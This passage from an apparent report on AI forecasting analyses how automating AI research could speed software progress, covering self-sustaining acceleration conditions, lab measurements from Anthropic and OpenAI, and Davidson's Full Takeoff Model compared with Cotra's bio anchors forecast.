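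Automating half the tasks doubles research effort, and automating 90% raises it tenfold. This requires the AI systems to do as much work as the entire human staff in the first case and nine times as much in the second. If a company can't run enough AI systems to do this, its staff take back some of the automated tasks, and research effort is then the sum of human and AI labour.

If AI output on the automated tasks is more than sufficient, effort rises further. Very cheap coding, for example, lets researchers test an idea that they would otherwise have had to think through. The gain depends on σ, which here measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. When σ is below 1, unlimited AI output can raise effort at most by a factor of

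(1/(1−x))^(1/(1−σ))

The remaining human tasks set this limit. If σ is 0, it equals 1/(1−x), so extra AI output adds nothing.

| Share of tasks AI does | Rise in effort if AI just keeps up | Limit if σ is 0.5 | Limit if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35× | 1.8× | 2.2× |
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 5.9× |
| 80% | 5× | 25× | 62× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× | 130,000× |

(Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which he takes from GATE.)

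### Eight years become about five

Suppose effective compute still has to grow by four orders of magnitude before transformative AI arrives. It has been growing by 0.5 orders a year, half from software and half from hardware and spending, so the wait would be eight years. Now suppose that x rises steadily from 0 to 1 over this distance, and that software progress speeds up in proportion to research effort while the other half continues as before. When AI does a share x of the tasks, effective compute grows by

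0.25 + 0.25/(1−x)

orders of magnitude a year. Adding up the time over the whole distance gives 16 · (1 − ln 2), or about 4.9 years.

| Stretch | Share of tasks AI does | Years without AI help | Years with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order of magnitude | 0 to 25% | 2 | 1.9 |
| Second | 25 to 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Third | 50 to 75% | 2 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 75 to 100% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 8 | 4.9 |

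Most of the saving comes in the second half, so a forecaster who looked only at the first two years would barely notice the effect. The formula implies unlimited effort as x approaches 1, which is absurd, but this hardly affects the total. Capping software progress at ten times its original pace would lengthen the wait by less than a month. The path of x matters more. If AI does only half the tasks by the time the target is reached, the wait is 6.8 years.

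The example also ignores diminishing returns. It assumes that five times as much research effort makes software progress five times as fast, however many improvements have already been found. If λ and β are both 1, faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the wait is about 6.3 years instead of 4.9.

The calculation also leaves out the compute used for experiments. If compute has half the weight in research input and the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1, the wait is 6.2 years even without diminishing returns. With diminishing returns included as well, AI help would save well under two years of the original eight. If compute and labour are harder to substitute for each other than this, it would save even less.

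### When does the acceleration sustain itself?

None of these calculations covers what happens after the target is reached. Automating research could raise research effort a hundredfold and cause a burst of fast progress that fades as improvements become harder to find. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if the growth rate of software efficiency keeps rising while human labour and physical computing stay fixed.

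Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for this by following a small improvement around the loop. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let e_C be the elasticity of AI capability with respect to software efficiency, and e_R the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability. In the notation of the input-driven equation, the steps are:

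1. Software efficiency A rises by 1%. Even if research effort stays the same, dA/dt changes by (1 − β)%, because earlier discoveries affect later research.
2. AI capability rises by e_C%, and research effort therefore rises by e_R · e_C%.
3. The extra effort raises dA/dt by a further λ · e_R · e_C%.
4. The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A. Since A is 1% higher, the growth rate rises only if dA/dt has risen by more than 1%.

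This requires

(1 − β) + λ · e_R · e_C > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

r · e_R · e_C > 1

where r is the returns to research, λ/β. Good returns to research are therefore not enough if better AI adds little to research effort. Strong AI researchers aren't enough either if they are working on problems with very low returns.

If AI systems do all the research and their labour is the only input, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. The product e_R · e_C is then 1, and the condition becomes r > 1. Davidson and Houlden study this case, with a central estimate of 1.2 for r.

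The condition leaves out money, but Cunningham and colleagues add a version in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, so this loop already exists. It could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but it works more slowly because the chips and data centres have to be built.

### About 15% needed, about 9% estimated

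To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 7 points when compute triples. They assume that better software has the same effect as more compute, so e_C is 6.5. If r is 1, the condition holds when e_R is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

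Their estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 with the coding agent Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed in spring 2026 reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half of what the condition requires. Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

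The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects. Staff productivity is also only one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one-third and experiment compute has the rest, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort by only 3% per point.

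Two other uncertainties could reverse the conclusion. First, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became useful for research very quickly. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. Second, the threshold depends on r. If r is 2, which is still plausible, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. If r is 0.5, the threshold rises to 31%. The calibration gives some reason to think that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but the 15% threshold is uncertain.

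Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate e_R, based on spending. They multiply the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems by a measure of how much a more capable system is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Based on older data, this measure is between 0.15 and 0.3 per index point. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget on them would fall just short. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share, although OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the computing it uses for internal coding suggests that the share is rising fast.

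An acceleration could also start and then stop. If AI improves only one part of the training process, the other parts eventually use nearly all the compute. When two parts each use half the training compute, eliminating one only doubles software efficiency. Some parts also have little room to improve, such as code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity. And AI might become very good at tasks with clear scores, such as speeding up training code, without getting much better at the work that would make it transformative. Rapid growth in A would then bring the forecast date forward less than the equation implies.

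### How fast would it be after full automation?

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software-driven acceleration would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. They measure these years of progress at recent rates, including gains from both software and computing. The range is wide because they are uncertain about r and about how far software is from its limits.

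An r above 1 does not by itself imply anything so dramatic. Suppose AI systems have just taken over all the research, λ is 1, and efficiency is tripling each year. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before, and the pace of progress reaches ten times its initial level after 4.9 years. If r is 1.9, the pace reaches that level after 1.7 years. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before.

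Chan and colleagues give a tenfold increase within about a year and a half, based on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9. In the simple calculation, that speed needs an r at the top of this range or a faster start. A faster start is quite likely, because the leading companies employ thousands of researchers and AI could add far more. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match top researchers at today's running costs, a single developer's current computing could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Even with an r below 1, so much added labour would probably bring a burst of rapid progress, although a shortage of computing for experiments would weaken it.

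If r stays constant above 1, the equation implies that software efficiency, A, reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this result comes partly from the equation's form. Economists usually make dA/dt proportional to a power of A, and any power above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. If dA/dt is instead proportional to A · log A, the growth rate still rises forever, but A is finite at every date. A forecaster can therefore expect progress to accelerate without expecting it to become arbitrarily fast within a few years.

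Ord also points out that each cycle of the loop takes time, because developers have to train an improved system before it can help to improve the next one. If this generation time has a fixed minimum, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large the improvement in each generation. In the example with an r of 1.2, the first eight doublings of efficiency take a little over three years. The ninth would take less than three months, which is about as long as some large training runs take now. Beyond that point, the equation is reliable only if developers can shorten the loop, perhaps by improving an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one.

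Generation time matters much more for forecasting the year after transformative AI arrives than for forecasting the arrival date. In the example with four orders of magnitude, the fourth takes about five months, so the loop could complete at least one cycle even with three-month training runs.

### Two conditions instead of one

Most of this work assumes full automation. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper shows that acceleration can sustain itself even if AI never does quite all the research, as long as the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough. Without full automation, however, two things have to improve quickly.

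AI systems can contribute more to research by improving in efficiency or capability. Efficiency here means the research output they produce per unit of computing on tasks they can already do, and capability means the share of tasks they can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI output becomes abundant on some tasks, but progress is limited by how fast humans do the rest. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks. The pace of research is therefore limited by whichever improves more slowly.

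Each condition requires a return to research above 1. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 log points a year, by the growth of research staff, 0.86, and gets a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's test suite that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and gets a return of 3.45.

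| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions hold | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together.

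The efficiency return is only slightly above 1, and only if research input excludes computing. With Cunningham and colleagues' measure of research input, which counts chips as well as staff and triples each year, the return is 0.84, and progress would slow down. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute, so his results apply if AI labour can fully replace human labour and compute for experiments never runs short.

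His capability estimate assumes that performance on METR's tasks carries over to real research. Most of those tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas researchers often have to decide which goals are worth pursuing. Companies' own measurements partly test this assumption.

### What AI systems contribute at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research and development AI leads. Anthropic divides its work on models into 378 categories, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each one. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of this work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

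If these figures measure x, the share of work that still needs humans fell from 99% to 74% in five months. At that rate it would halve in about a year, whereas Tadepalli's central estimates imply that it falls to about a twelfth of its size each year. Putting Anthropic's rate into his formula gives a capability return of just under 1 instead of 3.45. Five months of data from one company aren't conclusive, especially as AI's share of the work rose so quickly from almost nothing, but they suggest that capability could be a bottleneck too.

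With an x of 26%, research effort rises at least 1.35-fold under the task formula, and at most about 2.2-fold if σ is 0.61. This fits Anthropic's report in the same month that it believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

METR then made an outside assessment, for which its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is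 Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

This acceleration is greater than one would expect from the 26% figure. If software had provided half of earlier progress and growth in computing had not changed, software progress would have to be 2.8 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast, which is above the 2.2-fold limit. One likely explanation is that AI also helps with much of the work it doesn't lead, and the share doesn't include that help. Computing may also have grown faster, or Anthropic's models may have improved more on benchmarks than in general. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold.

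Outsiders can't check which explanation is right. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What AI systems contribute at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but so had the computing power available to run them. Agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs, and did very little high-level planning.

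OpenAI published newer figures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

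None of these figures can be used as x. A success rate covers only the tasks researchers chose to give agents, and they presumably don't hand over the ones agents do badly. Hours of agent work don't measure research output, since an agent may spend a day on something a person would have done in an hour or not done at all. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures.

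### Why a share of tasks is not a speed-up

Even an accurate value of x gives the rise in research labour only if AI keeps up and humans can move to the remaining tasks. Researchers also have to check what AI systems produce. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

Growth in a single activity, such as coding, can be a misleading measure of growth in useful output. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a LessWrong post, Thomas Kwa considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work used to take half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could at most double useful output. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that the bottleneck is not strict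 or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old code. Engineers may be trying many more ideas and finding good ones about as often as before.

Faster research labour then has to produce faster progress, and estimates of this step differ widely. Anthropic reported that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough to double progress, and puts the figure implied by another group's forecasting model at about eight times.

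The disagreement is largely about how much labour matters compared with experiments. If software provides half of progress and computing keeps growing as before, software progress has to triple for total progress to double. With λ and σ both equal to 1, this takes a fivefold rise in labour if labour's weight in research input is about 0.7, an eightfold rise if it is about 0.5, and a 40-fold rise if it is 0.3. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would speed up total progress by about a quarter if the weight is 0.3, and by about 80% if it is 0.7.

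## How far did the first full input-driven model move the dates?

In 2023 Tom Davidson combined these feedback loops into a complete forecast, the Full Takeoff Model. He kept the framework of the biological anchors report and Cotra's estimates of the training requirement. Cotra had projected algorithms, hardware and spending as separate trends, but Davidson calculated progress in algorithms and hardware from research effort and let AI speed up all three. For the same training requirements, his dates are five to ten years earlier than hers. Faster software progress probably accounts for only two or three of those years.

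Davidson's milestone is harder to reach than transformative AI. He forecasts when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that companies could profitably automate a task within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does these tasks now.

### One step through the model

Each step starts from the effective compute of the largest training run, which is software efficiency times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent. The model converts this into the share of tasks that AI can do, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. Davidson's best guess is that AI can do 20% of tasks after a run of 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after a run of 10³⁶. He calls this difference, here four orders of magnitude, the effective FLOP gap.

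Suppose the largest run has just reached 10³² FLOP, and that a step lasts one year.

1. AI takes over 20% of tasks, if there are enough chips to run it. In the model there nearly always are.
2. Research effort rises. By the task formula, automating 20% of research multiplies effort by at least 1.25, and by nearly 2 if AI output on those tasks is abundant. Human research spending grows as well, and the two effects multiply.
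3. The extra research improves software. Efficiency would have doubled every 2.2 years without AI, and now doubles every 1.1 to 1.8 years if no effort is lost to duplication.
4. AI speeds up chip design in the same way, but factories still have to make the new chips, which add only gradually to the existing stock.
5. AI also raises the output of the whole economy, and spending on computing grows with it.
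6. The model multiplies the three parts together again. If software has improved by 48%, FLOP per dollar by 28% and spending by 25%, the next year's largest run has about 2.4 times as much effective compute. AI can then do a few more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses the same kind of equation for the economy, hardware research and software research. In software research, computing power for experiments takes the place of physical capital, so a shortage of it can hold back progress no matter how much AI labour is available.

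AI contributes little to the growth of research effort at first. In a simplified version of the model without bottlenecks, its contribution is the share of tasks it does multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year and human research spending at 25%, AI becomes the larger source of growth once it does a quarter of the tasks. With bottlenecks, Davidson thinks the threshold is closer to 35%.

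For most of the forecast, the model therefore behaves much like a fixed trend. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy gives median doubling times from 10,000 simulations, counted back from the year of full automation:

| Years before full automation | Software efficiency doubles every | FLOP per dollar doubles every | World economy doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
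| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

Five years before the end, software efficiency is still growing at about the rate Cotra assumed. Nearly all the acceleration comes after that.

### A software rate taken from the 2020 report

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates r, the returns to research, from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image classifiers, which is equivalent to a continuous growth rate of 52% a year. For research input, he uses the economist Tamay Besiroglu's estimate, based on the number of people publishing papers, that inflation-adjusted spending on computer vision research grew by about 20% a year from 2012 to 2020. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 2.5.

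Davidson then halved it, because Cotra had made a similar adjustment for transformative models and he wanted to "remain consistent with Bio Anchors". With this change, software efficiency doubles about every 2.5 years and r is 1.25, so each doubling of cumulative research spending produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. In the input-driven equation, this means β is 0.8 if λ is 1.

He assumed that research spending would keep growing at 20% a year until governments and companies "wake up" to AI's economic potential, and at 25% a year after that. In the model, the wake-up happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Multiplying these growth rates by 1.25 gives software growth of 25% a year before the wake-up and 31% after it, or doubling times of 2.8 and 2.2 years.

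Cotra's rate was about 28% a year, so calculating software progress from human research changed almost nothing. From 2020 to 2044, Davidson's two rates would give 2.6 and 3.2 orders of magnitude of improvement, and Cotra's initial rate would give 2.9. That difference would move the date by less than a year. Any large effect on the date has to come from AI doing some of the research.

The calibration also depends heavily on which field's figure is used. Besiroglu's figures for other fields were 36% a year for language processing and 42% for research on graphs, and using 42% would have halved r again. Davidson thought such rates looked too high to be real. He let r range from 0.8 to 5 in his simulations. Later estimates of r for language models are around 1, fairly close to his central value, but they come from efficiency and research input that have both grown several times faster than he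 assumed.

### Five to eight years at equal requirements

Davidson compared his dates with Cotra's for three training requirements, widening the gap as the requirement rises.

| Training requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Cotra's trends | Full Takeoff Model | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 |
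| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 8 |

The table understates the difference because Cotra's dates are for transformative AI, while Davidson's are for full automation, which he assumes takes ten times as much effective compute. Going by Cotra's column, needing ten times as much compute delays the date by two to four years, so Davidson's dates for the same milestone would be earlier by about another two to four years.

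He also ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn values, taking the training requirement from a slightly modified version of Cotra's distribution. The median year for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 for her method. (The date varies a little between versions of the model. Its online description gives 2045, and *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 recalculation, describes the original forecast as around 2040.) The simulated dates vary by much more than this ten-year difference. A tenth of the simulations reach full automation before 2030, and a fifth have not reached it by 2070. The project's *Monte Carlo analysis* page gives an 89% chance of reaching it before 2100.

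The training requirement affects the date at least as much as the change of model does. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033. Readers who disagree with Cotra's brain-based estimates could therefore change this one input and move the date as far as Davidson did by rebuilding the rest of the forecast.

### How much of the shift comes from software?

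Davidson attributes about six years to earlier AI systems, which speed up software and hardware research and enlarge the economy before full automation arrives. Another two years come from spending on the largest training run. This spending keeps doubling about every three years in Davidson's forecast, while in Cotra's it slows to the growth rate of the economy.

Together these effects make the date eight years earlier, but the middle row of the table shows a shift of only six years because other parts of the model delay it. The harder milestone is probably one of them, and slower hardware progress may be another. Until the wake-up, hardware improves more slowly than in Cotra's forecast because spending on chip research had recently been growing by only 4 or 5% a year.

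The ten-year difference between the medians also comes partly from accounting for how long a model works on each problem. Developers can often get better results by letting it work longer, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. Davidson estimates that this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and that including it brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. A forecaster who assumes a fixed trend in algorithmic progress could include this effect just as easily, because it doesn't depend on how algorithms improve.

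Software, hardware and the economy speed each other up, so the six years can't be divided exactly among them, but the doubling times above allow a rough split. Between ten years and two years before full automation, the annual growth of software efficiency and FLOP per dollar each becomes 0.15 orders of magnitude faster, and that of the economy 0.11 faster. Software accounts for just over a third of the total increase, or about half if the comparison runs to one year before full automation. On this basis, two to three of the six years are due to software.

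This is only an approximation. Each doubling time is a separate median, so the figures in one row may come from different simulations, and some of the increase in hardware progress comes from human spending. Without faster software, hardware and the economy would also have accelerated less. Hardware improves so much in the model because its estimated returns are very high, with each doubling of cumulative research spending producing about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. AI labour therefore achieves more in chip design than in software, although the results take longer to reach the training run.

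In a separate sensitivity analysis, Davidson moved each parameter from a cautious value to an aggressive one and ranked the parameters by their effect on takeoff speed, which he measures as the time between 20% and full automation. The returns to software research ranked fourth, behind the training requirement, the effective FLOP gap and the loss from having many researchers work in parallel.

Assuming a faster rate of software progress would have brought Davidson's date forward by about as many years as AI's work on software did. Most measurements in particular fields show efficiency doubling every one to two years, and Davidson estimates that a rate in this range would bring the date forward by two to five years. He took his slower rate from Cotra, and undoing Cotra's adjustment, so that r is 2.5, brings the date forward by about three years. Part of this gain comes through the feedback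 loop, because higher returns also make AI researchers more productive.

### Why a wider gap brings the date forward

In Davidson's model, a wider gap between partly and fully capable AI brings full automation sooner, as long as the requirement for full automation stays the same. If that requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to six means that AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 10³². AI then starts to help with research sooner, and the wake-up also comes sooner.

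In a simple version of Davidson's model, the rate of progress is inversely proportional to the share of tasks still left to humans. If that share falls steadily as effective compute grows, AI halves the time from no automation to full automation. For example, if effective compute has to grow by six orders of magnitude over that period, and would grow by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year without AI, the transition takes 7.5 years instead of 15.

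| | AI helps over the last three orders of magnitude | AI helps over all six |
|---|---|---|
| Years before AI starts to help | 7.5 | 0 |
| Years from first help to full automation | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Total wait | 11.25 | 7.5 |

With the wider range, full automation comes almost four years earlier, but the transition takes twice as long. So for a given training requirement, a forecaster who expects AI to go suddenly from limited to fully capable should also expect full automation to come later.

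In Davidson's central scenario, crossing the gap takes about five years with AI's help and about twelve without it. Across five scenarios compared in an appendix to the full report, AI help shortens the crossing by a factor of 1.7 to 4.5.

The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude is weak, and Davidson thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. Extrapolations of how language models improve with training compute suggest that the last benchmark in a set would take four to five orders of magnitude more compute to master than the first, and paid work is more varied than benchmarks. Comparisons with human brains suggest a smaller gap. Studies suggest that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points, so one ten times as large would add about 110, roughly the difference between someone who could do few jobs and someone who could do nearly all of them. If training compute grows with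 the square of model size, that is a gap of two orders of magnitude. But this comparison doesn't account for how uneven AI abilities are. Calculators, for example, have long been better than people at arithmetic but can't do anything else.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft argues that the range of human skill within one field, such as Go, is weak evidence of how much harder the hardest paid tasks are for AI than the easiest. The reviewer also objects that several of Davidson's figures are lower bounds, so he should take the largest instead of averaging them. This objection seems right, and it suggests a gap wider than four orders of magnitude. The reviewer concludes that the transition could be slower than the model predicts. By the model's logic, full automation would then also come earlier.

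### Missing delays, missing data and sudden jumps

The model assumes that companies use AI as soon as it can do a task, and that the people it replaces move to other work at once. Both assumptions make the date too early. Davidson replies that delays should be short where they matter most, in AI research and chip production. This work doesn't involve direct contact with the public, so it faces less regulation and less resistance from customers. His definition of "readily" already allows a year for adjustment. To account for the remaining delays, he lengthened his estimates for the time between 20% and full automation by about 30%.

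His reply is convincing for software research but less so for the economy as a whole. He concedes that the model's growth rates for the world economy are too high because it leaves out these delays. In the rough split above, the economy accounts for 15 to 27% of the acceleration, so removing its contribution entirely would delay the date by about 1 to 1.5 years.

The reviewer's deeper objection is that a shorter gap cannot substitute for a delay. A fixed delay between an advance and its use would limit the final acceleration, as the generation time does in Ord's argument, but it would hardly change the date.

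The model also treats computing and software as the inputs to AI development, with no separate input for training data or the simulated environments in which AI systems practise. Davidson accepts this and says the error could go either way, depending on how quickly developers can get more of either. Rising investment and AI labour would increase the supply of data too, but high-quality data wasn't doubling every one to three years, as computing and software were.

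The reviewer has a different reason for expecting AI to arrive sooner than the model predicts, which is that new methods may bring jumps in ability that a smooth measure of efficiency can't capture. The reviewer's example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Davidson gives a 6% chance to a jump around the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He finds the specific arguments for such jumps unconvincing, but they are the main reason he raised his probability of a transition lasting less than a year by about ten percentage points.

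A related criticism is that the model multiplies software efficiency by physical computing, which implies that a better method saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. The reviewer cites measurements in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as training compute to the power of 0.18. Between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP, the advantage would grow by a further factor of about 150, equivalent to more than five years of progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Gundlach and colleagues have since found the same pattern in their own experiments. Davidson mentions that some improvements help more in large runs and treats this as a reason progress might be faster than on image classifiers, but he still settles on Cotra's slower rate.

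### Guessed parameters and assumed investment

Davidson describes his investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". To estimate how fast the world could expand chip production, he looked at the growth of munitions output in the Second World War (mostly 20 to 45% a year), the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC and the time it takes to build a chip factory, and settled on 22%. He addresses this uncertainty mainly through the random simulations, and also offers an online version of the model in which readers can enter their own values. The simulations show how far the result could move if the model's equations are right, but they don't test the equations.

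That would require testing the model against events. The reviewer compares the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750, and suggests starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following ten years. This would be a weak test, because Davidson used data from those years to set the parameters. The reviewer still found the report close to the best that this kind of analysis can do. A comment on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's announcement of the work, similarly calls the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

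The model's assumptions about investment matter most for the choice between fixed trends and research inputs. Davidson acknowledges that he doesn't model why companies and governments invest, and calls his treatment of spending before and after the wake-up "hacky". Human spending on software research grows by 20% a year before the wake-up and 25% a year after it, regardless of the returns on earlier investment. Until AI does a substantial share of the research, software efficiency follows directly from r and these two growth rates, which the forecaster has to choose.

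## Did the 2020 forecast miss because of its rate or its form?

It is too early to check Cotra's median date of 2052, but the forecast looks like a miss because most forecasters now expect transformative AI much sooner. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander puts the range of current forecasts at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's median forecast. The growth rates behind her date are easier to check. Software efficiency has grown much faster than Cotra assumed, and much faster than Davidson assumed in 2023 with an input-driven model.

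### Two comparisons of assumed and measured growth

Cotra and Davidson both projected that software efficiency would grow about 1.3× a year, while the usual estimate for language models is about 3×. Alexander combines this error with the one in physical computing and calculates that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, when it actually grew 10.7×. He draws on John Crox's 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model, which puts expected growth at 2.5× and actual growth at about 12×.

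| Growth per year | Alexander: assumed | Alexander: measured | Crox: assumed | Crox: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× | 1.25× | 3× |
| Physical computing | 2.8× | 3.6× | 2.0× | 4× to 5× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 2.5× | 12× |

(The assumed figures for physical computing are what remains after dividing effective compute by software efficiency.)

The measured totals differ because the growth of physical computing can be calculated in two ways. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips in the largest training runs has grown 1.69× a year, the speed of each chip 1.41× and the length of the runs 1.53×. Multiplying these gives about 3.6×, Alexander's figure. But Epoch doesn't have all three numbers for every model, and a trend fitted directly to training compute gives 4.2×. Multiplying that by 3× for software gives 12.5× a year, close to Crox's total.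 For frontier language models alone, Epoch estimates that training compute has grown about 5× a year since 2020, which would raise the total to 15×.

The assumed totals are harder to reconcile. Alexander gives 3.6× both as the measured growth of physical computing and as the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, but the second use may be a slip. He also writes that they were close on spending and hardware prices but ignored the lengthening of training runs. Removing the effect of longer runs from 3.6× leaves 2.4×, and multiplying that by 1.3 gives an assumed total of about 3.1×.

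Crox's 2.5× comes from the starting settings of Davidson's online model, where that growth lasts only until around 2029. The share of the world's chips used for training then reaches a limit of 10%, and physical computing grows by only about 25% a year after that.

Cotra's error depends on the period. If the largest run cost $5 million in 2020, her forecast of $1 billion by 2025 implies that spending grows 2.9× a year. Cheaper hardware multiplies that by 1.3, so physical computing grows about 3.8× a year. This is close to what Epoch measured, so her error up to 2025 was almost entirely in software. After 2025, she has spending double only every two years, which cuts annual growth to 1.9× for physical computing and about 2.5× for effective compute.

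On a log scale, software accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in Alexander's comparison but only a little over half in Crox's. So whether a single wrong rate explains most of the miss depends partly on the comparison used.

### Recalculating the 2023 model

Crox changed two things in Davidson's model, first separately and then together.

| Change | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
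| Measured growth of computing and software | late 2034 |
| New estimate of what AI could already automate | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The first change rests mainly on Epoch's measurements, but Crox had to choose how to fit them into the model. For software, he kept Davidson's r of 1.25 and raised the growth of research labour and computing to 2.4× a year. He chose 2.4 because 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is about 3, which matches the measured growth of efficiency. The recalculation therefore can't test whether research inputs drive progress, because Crox worked out the growth of the inputs from the measured progress.

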